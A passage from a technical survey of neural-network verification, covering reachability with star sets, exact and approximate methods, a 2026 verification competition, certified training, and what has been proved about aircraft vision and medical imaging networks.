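Some verifiers calculate the whole reachable set instead of a limit on one output. The NNV tool from Vanderbilt University does this with star sets, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define by a centre $c$, a list of directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ called generators, and linear constraints on how far to go in each direction:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i v_i \;:\; P\,t \le q \,\Big\}.$$

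The matrix $P$ and the vector $q$ hold the constraints. For the two-input network, the centre is $(0, 0)$, the generators are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the constraints keep $t_1$ and $t_2$ between −1 and 1. The first layer's weights turn the generators into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and leave the constraints unchanged. The possible pairs of sums form a diamond with corners at $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$. Intervals describe the square around this diamond. The square's corner at $(2, 2)$ produced the false limit of 4.

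At a ReLU, an exact analysis cuts the star where the sum is zero, keeps the positive part unchanged and sets the negative part to zero. After both ReLUs, it finds the largest $y$ in each piece by linear programming, which maximises a linear formula under linear constraints. The largest value across the pieces is 2. Each cut can double the number of stars, so an approximate analysis avoids cutting. It adds one new variable for the node's output $h$, with the constraints $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h \le (z+2)/2$. This leaves a single star, but the limit on $y$ is 3 again.

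Exact analysis is better than approximate analysis only if it finishes. Tumlin and colleagues tried both on 20 instances of the third ACAS Xu property, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The exact analysis proved 8 and ran out of time on 9. The approximate analysis proved 10 and left 7 undecided, taking 0.69 seconds on average. Each found three counterexamples.

Stars suit semantic perturbations because a generator can be an entire image. The previous chapter's change of contrast and brightness, $a\,x_0 + b$, is a star whose centre is the photograph $x_0$. One generator is also the photograph, with weight $a - 1$, and the other is an all-white image, with weight $b$. Noise that changes each colour value independently would need a separate generator for every value. Tumlin and colleagues use the same definition for video and three-dimensional scans, where each generator is a whole volume.

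### Exact methods and why they can be slow

Katz, Barrett and colleagues based Reluplex, the verifier used for the original ACAS Xu proofs, on the simplex method for linear programming. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables. It first looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, including the condition that the specification is violated, even if some outputs differ from what the ReLU would compute from its input. It then repairs these mismatches one by one and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample.

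Mixed-integer programming is another exact method, and α,β-CROWN uses it for some smaller networks. It gives each ReLU a switch $d$ that must be 0 or 1. For a sum $z$ between −2 and 2, the conditions are

$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge z,\quad h \le 2d,\quad h \le z + 2(1 - d).$$

If $d = 1$, these conditions force $h = z$, and if $d = 0$, they force $h = 0$. A solver first lets $d$ take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. Adding the last two conditions then gives $2h \le z + 2$, the same straight line as before, so the limit on $y$ is again 3. The solver tightens this limit by fixing the switches one at a time, so it also does branch and bound.

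As the first chapter mentioned, every known exact method can be extremely slow in the worst case. There is good reason to doubt that anyone will find a faster one, because a method that is fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle for which computer scientists have failed to find a fast general method in more than fifty years. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when $a = 0$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$. The node

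$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

returns 1 in that case and 0 in all others. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such nodes, it reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds.

Inputs between 0 and 1 would allow false solutions, so a second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for every variable. Each term is zero if $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The specification is that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is zero. A counterexample is then a solution to the puzzle, and a proof of the specification shows that the puzzle has no solution. Verification is called NP-hard because a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve all these puzzles quickly.

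The competition includes 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so verification can still be fast on many networks that people want to use.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran the tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks, each a group of related instances. The best tool on a benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 18 instances counted as much as one with 1,080. If tools disagreed, the organisers ran the network on the claimed counterexample. A valid counterexample disproved the property. If no tool found one, a "proved" answer was usually accepted.

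| Tool | Points out of 2,400 | Instances solved out of 3,373 | Answers counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked only seven tools. Vibecheck is new. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the result combines most of the methods described above.

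The totals overstate how advanced verification is for images, because almost a third of the instances (1,080) concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs, and the two leading tools solved all of them. NeuralSAT solved 963, but the organisers counted another 86 of its answers as incorrect, and the penalties left it with no points for the whole benchmark.

The count of incorrect answers includes both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof could lead to a dangerous network being used. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for false proofs by including properties with counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 instances but got one wrong, and scored 440 points. Vibecheck solved only 53 but got none wrong, and scored 530.

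An unsound tool can still give no incorrect answers on a benchmark. SobolBox looks for violations of a property by testing many inputs and searching further around the most promising ones, and it answers "proved" if it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox solved 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances without an incorrect answer. On a vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed images with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its 200 proofs need an independent check.

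### How realistic are the vision tasks?

The vision benchmarks include some large networks and familiar designs, but the images or the changes made to the images are often very small. The results below are for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Image size in pixels | Change to the image | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved or incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 224 × 224 | Noise on one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |
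| Reduced YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | Noise on all pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| MetaRoom indoor object classifier | 32 × 56 | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | Noise of 1 to 15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 32 × 32 | Noise of one brightness level | 123 | 0 | 77 |

YOLO is a widely used family of object detectors. For the benchmark, researchers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. The resulting detector predicts 845 boxes per image. The property to prove is that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. Proving it would rule out the detector losing the object entirely. A runway detector would also need limits on how far the box can move and how many false boxes appear.

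MetaRoom models physical changes more closely, because it calculates the image a camera would capture after moving forwards or turning. But the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre, and the rotations around 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in about a seventh of a microsecond. The benchmark also converts each movement into a separate range of values for each pixel, so the verifier has to cover many images that no camera movement could produce.

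The traffic-sign networks show that high test accuracy does not imply provable robustness. The most accurate one labels 96.45% of German signs correctly, but the tools did not prove any property for any of the three networks, and every answer they returned was a counterexample. However, the benchmark covers only three images per network, and noise of 15 brightness levels on every pixel is a demanding test.

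### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

The difficulty of verification depends more on how many ReLUs have inputs that can change sign within the input set than on how many weights the network has. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on 77 of the 200 instances for the vision transformers, which have only about 70,000. If the inputs of the two-input network lie between 0.9 and 1 for $x_1$ and between −0.1 and 0.1 for $x_2$, both sums stay between 0.8 and 1.1. Neither ReLU can switch, so $y = 2x_1$ throughout, and the verifier does not have to split.

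Some of the VGG-16 specifications allow only one pixel to change, so the inputs to most of the network's ReLUs stay on the same side of zero. The transformer specifications allow all 3,072 colour values to change. Transformers also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the image, and these products are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is. The choice of images accounts for part of the difference too, because the transformer benchmark excludes those that a simple bound could settle.

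Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. Suppose the sum $z$ entering a node always lies between 1 and 3, so that its ReLU never switches. The node's output is then simply $z$, which can also be written as

$$z = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z).$$

Both new ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, so a verifier may need many more splits to prove the same property of a rewritten network. The benchmark includes both original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 52.

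The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. Katz, Corso and colleagues built a taxiing system by joining an image generator to a controller. The competition's version has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 of its instances.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing the network. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds for a whole neighbourhood around each example and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. Relying only on interval bounds tends to make the network too cautious and costs accuracy, so a method called MTL-IBP mixes two penalties:

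$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the error on the worst input that a quick search can find, and $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the largest error that the interval bounds allow. A higher $\lambda$ makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy.

CNN-7, the CIFAR-10 network from the first chapter, was trained this way. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, its certified accuracy is 66.04%, 17.5 points below its ordinary accuracy of 83.54%. Images that α,β-CROWN could neither verify nor refute within the time limit account for 6.58 points of this gap. The other 11 or so points come from images that the network misclassifies after some change within the permitted range.

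Ladner and colleagues give no figures for the same network with ordinary training, but ordinary networks commonly exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, so certified training probably lowers accuracy by several points before anyone attempts a proof. The loss grows steeply with the size of the neighbourhood. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, CNN-7 labels only 57.19% of images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 35.49%.

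A network can also be so hard to verify that no one can say how robust it is. At 2/255, a wider version of CNN-7 is more accurate than the original, at 85.37%, but has a lower certified accuracy, at 60.28%. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the images when verifying the wider network. If all the unsettled images were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.61% for the wider network and 72.62% for the original, so the wider one may be more robust.

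The random seed used to train a network can have a large effect on how much a verifier can prove about it. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed, a number that determines details such as the initial weights. The networks' accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At $\varepsilon = 0.007$, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 54.3% of 100 test images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points.

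Part of this spread comes from the choice of $\varepsilon$. The average falls from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so even slightly different networks can get very different scores in that range. The verifier had only five minutes per image, so some low scores may reflect slow proofs rather than fragile networks. Le and Cao, who call the work preliminary, used ordinary training, and the spread may be smaller for networks with certified training. On a second dataset, of frost on Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

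Le and Cao compare these figures with eleven papers on improving certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. Most of those methods change the training, so the comparison does not show that their gains were due to chance, but it is a good reason to ask for results from several random seeds.

Proofs do not carry over when a developer retrains a network, even with the same data and settings. If the developer picks the seed with the best score, each proof about the chosen network remains valid, but the score may be higher than the network would get on new images. When Le and Cao divided their test images into two halves, a digit network that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. For the Mars networks, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

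### Conformal inference, a statistical alternative

If a network is too hard for any of these methods, a verifier can settle for a coverage guarantee, a bound that holds with a stated probability. NNV uses conformal inference to derive this bound from errors measured on a sample. It runs the network on random inputs from the set and trains a simpler model to imitate it. It then calculates the simpler model's reachable set and enlarges it by a safety margin. If the enlarged set contains no output that breaks the specification, NNV reports that the property holds.

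The margin comes from a fresh calibration sample. For each of $m$ new inputs, the tool measures how far the simpler model is from the network. Suppose it takes the second-largest of these errors as the margin, and the aim is to cover 99.9% of inputs. The margin is too small only if at most one of the $m$ inputs has an error among the worst 0.1%. To be 99.9% confident that this has not happened, $m$ must satisfy

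$$0.999^m + m \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{m-1} \le 0.001.$$

The smallest sample size that does is 9,230, which Tumlin and colleagues use. They applied the method to three randomly chosen properties of the reduced YOLO detector and got a result of "holds" for all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each. The time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so the method can handle networks with far too many switching ReLUs for a proof. These three properties are a weak test of that advantage, since α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties.

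The 99.9% coverage means that up to one in a thousand inputs may produce an output outside the calculated set. The 99.9% confidence means there is up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calibration sample was unrepresentative and the true coverage is lower. If a developer checks 1,000 properties with separate samples, about one of the guarantees may therefore be false. NNV's competition entry also includes this method, and the competition awards the same points for a correct answer with or without a proof.

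The guarantee also depends on how the tool samples its inputs. For local robustness, it samples random variations on one photograph, which rarely resemble the worst case. An image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 colour values. If each can change by up to $\varepsilon$, an adversary who brightens them all together shifts their average by $\varepsilon$. If they change independently and at random, the typical shift is only $\varepsilon/156$, because most of the changes cancel out. A detector that fails whenever the whole image becomes slightly brighter, as it might when a cloud passes, could therefore pass all 9,230 calibration runs.

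## What has been proved about aircraft vision networks?

Researchers have proved that several small aircraft vision networks give the same answer when an image changes in a limited way. They have also calculated a worst-case error for a network that estimates a camera's position from images of a scale model of runway markings. None of these results covers a full-size detector that finds runways during an approach, and most show only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

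### How a camera guides a landing

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) describes a three-stage vision system modelled on a design by Daedalean, a company that worked with EASA on learning assurance. A learned detector first draws a box around the runway. The software crops the image to this box, and a second network finds the runway's four corners and some of its edges in the crop. The last stage can use ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Guidance software then compares the pose with the planned path and steers the aircraft.

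If the detector misses the runway, the system has no position to report, and the pilot can take over. A box around a neighbouring parallel runway is worse, because later stages may then calculate an accurate position relative to the wrong runway. A badly placed box can also cut off the runway's corners. Benchmarks often accept a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width passes this test, but cropping to it would remove a third of the runway.

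Errors in the corners matter most when the runway is far away. By the pinhole formula, a runway of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears $w = cW/Z$ pixels wide. An estimator that relied only on this width would calculate

$$Z = \frac{cW}{w}.$$

For an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, $c$ is about 887. At 6,000 metres, a runway 40 metres wide spans about 5.9 pixels. If the network places the corners one pixel too far apart, the calculated distance drops to about 5,130 metres, an error of 870 metres. At 280 metres, the same mistake changes the distance by only about 2 metres. A practical system would also use the runway's length and combine several frames. Even so, a proof that no corner moves by more than one pixel is hard to interpret until someone converts that limit into metres.

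An error in the estimated position leads to an error in the flight path. If an aircraft on a 3-degree descent seems 870 metres closer to the runway than it is, it also seems about 45 metres too high, so the guidance software would steer it about 45 metres below the correct path. The controller cannot remove a constant error of this kind because it steers by the same wrong estimate. Errors that vary randomly from frame to frame do less harm because they partly cancel out.

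### LARD and its operational design domain

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset for the first stage. The original 2023 version contains images generated with Google Earth and a smaller set of hand-labelled images from real landing videos. It covers only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic.

LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 generated images from 260 major airports. The images come from three collections of satellite imagery (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The same list of camera poses was used for all five sources, so the dataset shows similar views in different renderings. The researchers measured the runway corners separately for each source because the runways' positions differ slightly between sources, and an error of a few metres at a corner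 would make a label unusable.

The operational design domain mostly specifies ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft is between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway threshold and within 3 degrees of the centreline, as seen from the threshold. Its path slopes down at between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees towards a point 305 metres beyond the threshold, so at 6,000 metres it may be about 200 to 570 metres above the runway. It may roll by up to 30 degrees at the far end of the range and up to 10 degrees close to the runway. The domain also requires good weather and a runway with standard threshold stripes.

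These ranges determine which runways the detector should find. For each runway in view, the labelling software checks whether the aircraft is within the permitted ranges for landing on it. One image can therefore contain a runway that the detector must find and another that it may ignore. The ranges are precise enough to use in a specification, but all five image sources are too complex to encode in a proof.

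A network does not learn exactly where the domain ends. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to find only runways within the domain, but it also found 4,632 of 8,178 runways just outside it. A specification has to state whether such detections are errors. The researchers' scoring method does not penalise them.

Their results also give reason to doubt that findings on synthetic images apply to real ones. A detector trained only on X-Plane images worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from all four other sources. A detector trained on all five sources did best overall. If changing the rendering software can make a detector fail, a proof about one simulator's images is weak evidence about a real camera. The LARD 2.0 benchmark cannot show whether the findings apply to real images, because its test images are also synthetic. Its generator also draws poses evenly from each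 range, whereas real approaches cluster around the planned path, so the benchmark does not measure a detector's error rate in service.

### An Airbus classifier for taxiing

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive verification study of an aircraft image network. The network is a prototype that labels each image as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. The images come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing, which ended in 2020. Each image is a greyscale crop of 224 by 224 pixels, reduced to 32 by 32. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

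The researchers used the verifier Marabou to check whether the correct labels survive noise, brightness changes and contrast changes. Their contrast formula differs slightly from the earlier $a\,x_0 + b$, because it stretches or shrinks each pixel's difference from an average value $\mu$:

$$x' = \mu + c\,(x_0 - \mu).$$

They also combined noise with brightness, but could not combine noise with contrast in the same way. The formula would multiply two unknowns, $c$ and the noisy pixel value, and most verifiers accept only linear operations on the input.

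| Change to the image (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 | 80 s |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 | 84 s |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 | 315 s |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 | 1,887 s |
| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 | 424 s |
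| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.4 | 69 | 533 | 495 | 652 s |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 19 s |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 | 29 s |
| Contrast, up to 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 | 64 s |

The contrast rows cover all 1,145 correctly labelled images. The others cover the 1,097 whose analysis finished within 80 hours.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce sensor noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day. But the comparison depends heavily on the sizes of the perturbations they chose. Even the lowest noise setting lets each of the 1,024 pixels change independently by about 13 brightness levels out of 255, whereas a brightness change has only one parameter. The study did not test noise of one or two levels,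 which is more typical in tests of local robustness.

The largest brightness changes are also unrealistic. The average pixel value is about 0.26, so subtracting 0.5 makes many pixels negative. A real camera would record these pixels as 0, but the encoding leaves them negative. The proof therefore covers images that no camera can record and may omit images that a real camera would record. The pair of ReLUs described earlier would fix this.

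Five noise levels and six brightness levels give 30 combinations per image. The researchers avoided checking each one by using monotonicity, meaning that a wider range of changes includes every narrower one. Suppose Marabou proves that an image's label stays the same under noise of up to 0.1 combined with brightness changes of up to 0.2. The proof also holds for smaller ranges, so it settles nine combinations. A counterexample for the same ranges would also hold for larger ones, so it would settle twelve. The algorithm starts with the most noise and the least brightness change. It lowers the noise after each counterexample and widens the brightness range after each proof, so it follows the boundary between the two outcomes. It ran the verifier 13,231 times, or about 12 times per image, and deduced 59% of the results. For image contrast, which has only one parameter, a binary search deduced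 62%.

### Two Boeing networks

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues verified two networks that Boeing had built for a US defence research programme. Their tool, Venus, is sound and complete and uses mixed-integer programming.

One network recognises people and vehicles in front of an aircraft and reports anything else as a novel object. Its colour images measure 255 by 255 pixels, and it has about 100,000 nodes. The researchers had to rewrite part of Venus before it could handle a network of this size. The new version uses the fact that each node in a convolutional network depends on only a small part of the previous layer. They tested 20 correctly classified images with a limit of two hours for each check:

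| Largest change to any pixel value | Proved | Counterexamples | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness level is about 0.004. Venus's proofs therefore cover only changes too small for an ordinary 8-bit camera to record. They may cover small rounding differences inside the software, but they do not cover any other photograph. At 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, Venus proved nothing. In one counterexample, the network reported a vehicle as a novel object, which would raise an unnecessary alarm.

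The other network advises a landing aircraft to go around if a vehicle might be in its way. It predicts the chance of a collision from eight numbers that give the position, heading and speed of both vehicles, so it avoids the problem of images. It has two layers of 128 nodes, and Venus answered each query in under a second. In 50 simulated situations without a collision, the researchers proved that the network never recommends going around when any input changes by up to 1.5. In 50 with a collision, they proved that it always recommends going around in 48 cases for changes of up to 0.05, and in 45 for changes of up to 1.5.

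When Kouvaros and colleagues changed one input at a time, the other vehicle's speed produced three counterexamples and each of the other inputs produced one. They suggest that speed produced more because its counterexamples may not be faults. If the other vehicle moves more slowly, the collision may not happen, and continuing to land may be right.

### When the camera moves

An aircraft's camera takes each picture from a slightly different position. Ordinary noise is a poor model of the resulting changes in the picture, because moving the edge of a white stripe by one pixel can turn a black pixel white. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), from the aircraft company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, calculate how a picture changes when the camera moves. A homography is the formula that relates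 two views of the same flat surface, such as a runway.

For each pixel in the new view, the method finds the point in the original photograph that would appear there and takes the brightness at that point. If the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, a pixel in the middle column shows what was previously at the horizontal position

$$u_0 = x_c + c \tan\psi,$$

where $x_c$ is the middle of the image. As $\psi$ increases, the pixel's brightness follows a curve. The method samples this curve and draws straight lines above and below it. A peak between two samples could still cross a line, so the method also calculates a limit $L$ on the curve's slope. If two samples have values $a$ and $b$ and are $d$ apart, the curve between them cannot rise above

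$$\frac{a + b + Ld}{2}.$$

For example, if the brightness is 0.2 at 0 degrees and 0.4 at 1 degree, and cannot change by more than 0.4 per degree, it cannot exceed 0.5 between those angles. The method moves the lines outwards until they are guaranteed to enclose the curve, then passes them to Venus. For a 5-degree rotation within the image plane, this took about 99 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph, compared with 910 seconds for an earlier method.

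The researchers applied the method to a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They trained it on images from the first version of LARD, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels so that current verifiers could handle them. They left out images where the runway was visible but very small. On 656 test images, the network missed 26 of 187 runways and reported 36 that were not there.

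Venus certified only 16% of the tested images against camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% against rotations of 1 degree. These movements are thousands of times larger than those in the verification competition's MetaRoom benchmark, but they are still small for an aircraft. With a 60-degree field of view, a 1-degree turn shifts an image 32 pixels wide by about half a pixel.

The result for 10 centimetres may reflect the method more than the network. If the runway is 1,000 metres away, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts the runway in the image by less than three thousandths of a pixel, which should rarely change an answer. However, the method lets each pixel vary independently between the lines around its curve, and those lines include a safety margin, which was 0.01 in the benchmark experiments. With the same margin here, the network would have to withstand noise of about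 two and a half brightness levels even if the camera stood still. Durand and colleagues do not report how many of the uncertified images had counterexamples. They recommend training networks specifically to withstand camera motion.

The formula for a moving camera also assumes that the scene is flat, which may not hold when there are hangars or trees in view. If the camera only turns, the formula is exact for scenes of any shape, but turning brings new scenery into view, and the method has to fill in the missing edge of the image with made-up pixels.

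### From corners to a position

Kouvaros and other co-authors have also studied networks that find keypoints, such as corners, for calculating an aircraft's pose. According to Bougacha and colleagues, Kouvaros's group used formal verification to give robustness guarantees for this stage of a landing system. Such a guarantee is closer to what guidance needs than a proof about a class label, because a bound on how much the predicted corners can change can lead to a bound on the position. But it would not show that the original predictions were correct.

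Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, instead bound the distance between the estimated pose and the true one. They extend the idea behind NNLander-VeriF, the camera built from ReLUs, to draw complete runway markings, including stripes and digits. The camera model produces a black and white image for any pose, and they train a network to recover the pose from the image. They then test the network on a grid of poses. If its largest error on the grid is $\epsilon$ and every pose lies within $\eta$ of a grid point, the error anywhere is at most

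$$\epsilon + \eta\,(1 + L_c L_n).$$

Here $L_c$ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and $L_n$ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The bound consists of the error at the nearest grid point, the distance to that point, and the change in the estimate over that distance. A smaller $\eta$ tightens the bound, but a pose has six coordinates, so halving the grid step requires 64 times as many images.

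The markings in the experiment measure only 0.3 by 0.1 metres, and the camera is 1.2 to 4 metres away. With a grid step of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees, the researchers tested more than five million poses. At the speed they report for their camera model, drawing the images would take about two days. The largest position error on the grid was 1.963 metres, and the certified bound is

$$1.963 + 0.05 \times (1 + 1 \times 0.3976) \approx 2.03 \text{ metres}.$$

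The corresponding bound on orientation is 31.45 degrees.

These bounds are too loose to be useful. A program that ignored the image and always answered with the middle of the permitted range would be wrong by at most about 1.64 metres in a straight line, or 20 degrees. The network is typically much more accurate, with a median error of 0.13 metres and 2.5 degrees on 10,000 sampled poses. It also gave an answer for every pose, whereas conventional geometric methods failed on at least 6% of them, though the best of these were more accurate when they worked. The same approach gave a more useful bound of 0.43 metres for a road sign seen from up to 1.5 metres away.

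The proof also has two gaps. It assumes that the image changes gradually as the camera moves, but a black and white pixel flips all at once, however small the movement. It also assumes that no two poses give the same image. The researchers base this on finding no duplicates on the grid, but they also explain that poses less than a pixel apart can look identical. A strict bound would have to account for both effects.

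### What a landing would require

| Network | Image | Frames | What the proof establishes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete landing system | Whole camera image, then a crop | A sequence | Would need to be correct | Would need to cover every airport in the domain |
| Airbus taxiing classifier | Crop reduced to 32 × 32 | One | Stable label | Selected images from recorded flights |
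| Boeing object classifier | 255 × 255 | One | Stable label | 20 selected images |
| Runway visibility classifier | Whole image reduced to 32 × 32 | One | Stable label | Selected images of single-runway airports |
| Pose estimator | Black and white markings, 640 × 480 | One | Correct within a loose bound, under the assumptions above | One set of markings, at model scale |

The closed-loop proofs for NNLander-VeriF and the taxiing systems do cover sequences, but they replace the real camera with a geometric or learned model.

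Even partial or failed proofs can help companies improve their networks and support certification. Airbus does not intend to use the classifier it tested, but such analyses are helping it develop more robust ones. The results also show engineers what to investigate next, such as camera noise. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to the training data. Durand and colleagues chose a low-criticality function in line with guidance from EASA and the FAA, and present their method as support for certification.

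Verifying a reduced version does not show that the full-size system is safe, because a detector for large images has different weights and needs its own proof. Reducing the image also removes much of the task. At 6,000 metres, the 40-metre runway that covers six pixels in a LARD 2.0 image would cover less than a fifth of a pixel in a 32-by-32 image. Kouvaros and colleagues call scalability the biggest challenge for industrial use. For full-size runway detectors, other researchers have developed coverage guarantees and runtime monitors, which do not require a proof about the whole network.

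The objection does not apply if the aircraft itself reduces the image and uses the small network. For example, averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224-pixel crop into a 32-pixel one. If no original pixel changes by more than 0.05, no average can change by more than 0.05, so a robustness proof for the small image also covers the larger one. This could work for classifying a vehicle that fills the crop during taxiing, but not for finding a distant runway, which would disappear when the image was reduced.

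## What has been proved about medical imaging networks?

Researchers have proved that some small classifiers of X-rays and skin photographs keep their answer when the whole image gets slightly brighter or darker. They have also computed which voxels of a coarse kidney outline change class after certain disturbances. As with the aircraft networks, these results concern stability around individual images, not correctness. Engineers can prove that some older, hand-designed methods for medical images meet a specification, but *Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing* (2019) described this as much more challenging for neural networks.

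### Thousands of decisions per scan

Many scans are three-dimensional, so doubling the resolution in every direction produces eight times as many voxels. A segmentation network also has to classify each voxel. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) points out that even a volume of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels requires 32,768 decisions, whereas an image classifier makes one.

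Medical datasets often cover only 30 to 50 patients because labelling a volume takes an expert a lot of work. Researchers discourage reusing a network trained on so few people and usually train a new one for each dataset. A proof about one published network therefore has little direct value to a hospital that uses another.

Most of these networks follow a design from 2015 called U-Net. The first half shrinks the volume in steps while picking out features, and the second half enlarges it until there is one output per voxel. Because shrinking loses fine detail, skip connections copy values directly from the first half to the second. Information from one voxel can then reach a later node by two routes, and a verifier that doesn't account for this will calculate bounds that are too loose.

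### A scanner's uneven brightness

The magnetic fields inside an MRI scanner are never perfectly even, so the same tissue can look brighter on one side of the head than on the other. This smooth variation in brightness is called a bias field. *On the computational assessment of white matter hyperintensity progression* (Valdés Hernández, González-Castro and colleagues, 2016) reports that even a subtle bias field affects measurements of change over time in bright patches of the brain's white matter. Chest X-rays have bias fields too, and *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers had rarely examined how robust networks are to them.

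A bias field is a physical effect within one image and is unrelated to dataset bias. It would still occur in a perfectly representative dataset, and a proof about bias fields would not show whether a dataset left out a whole group of patients.

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, describe the field with a polynomial. In an image of $n$ by $m$ pixels, the pixel at position $(i, j)$ changes from $x_{ij}$ to

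$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} \sum_{s=0}^{k} \sum_{t=0}^{k} a_{st} \left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^s \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^t.$$

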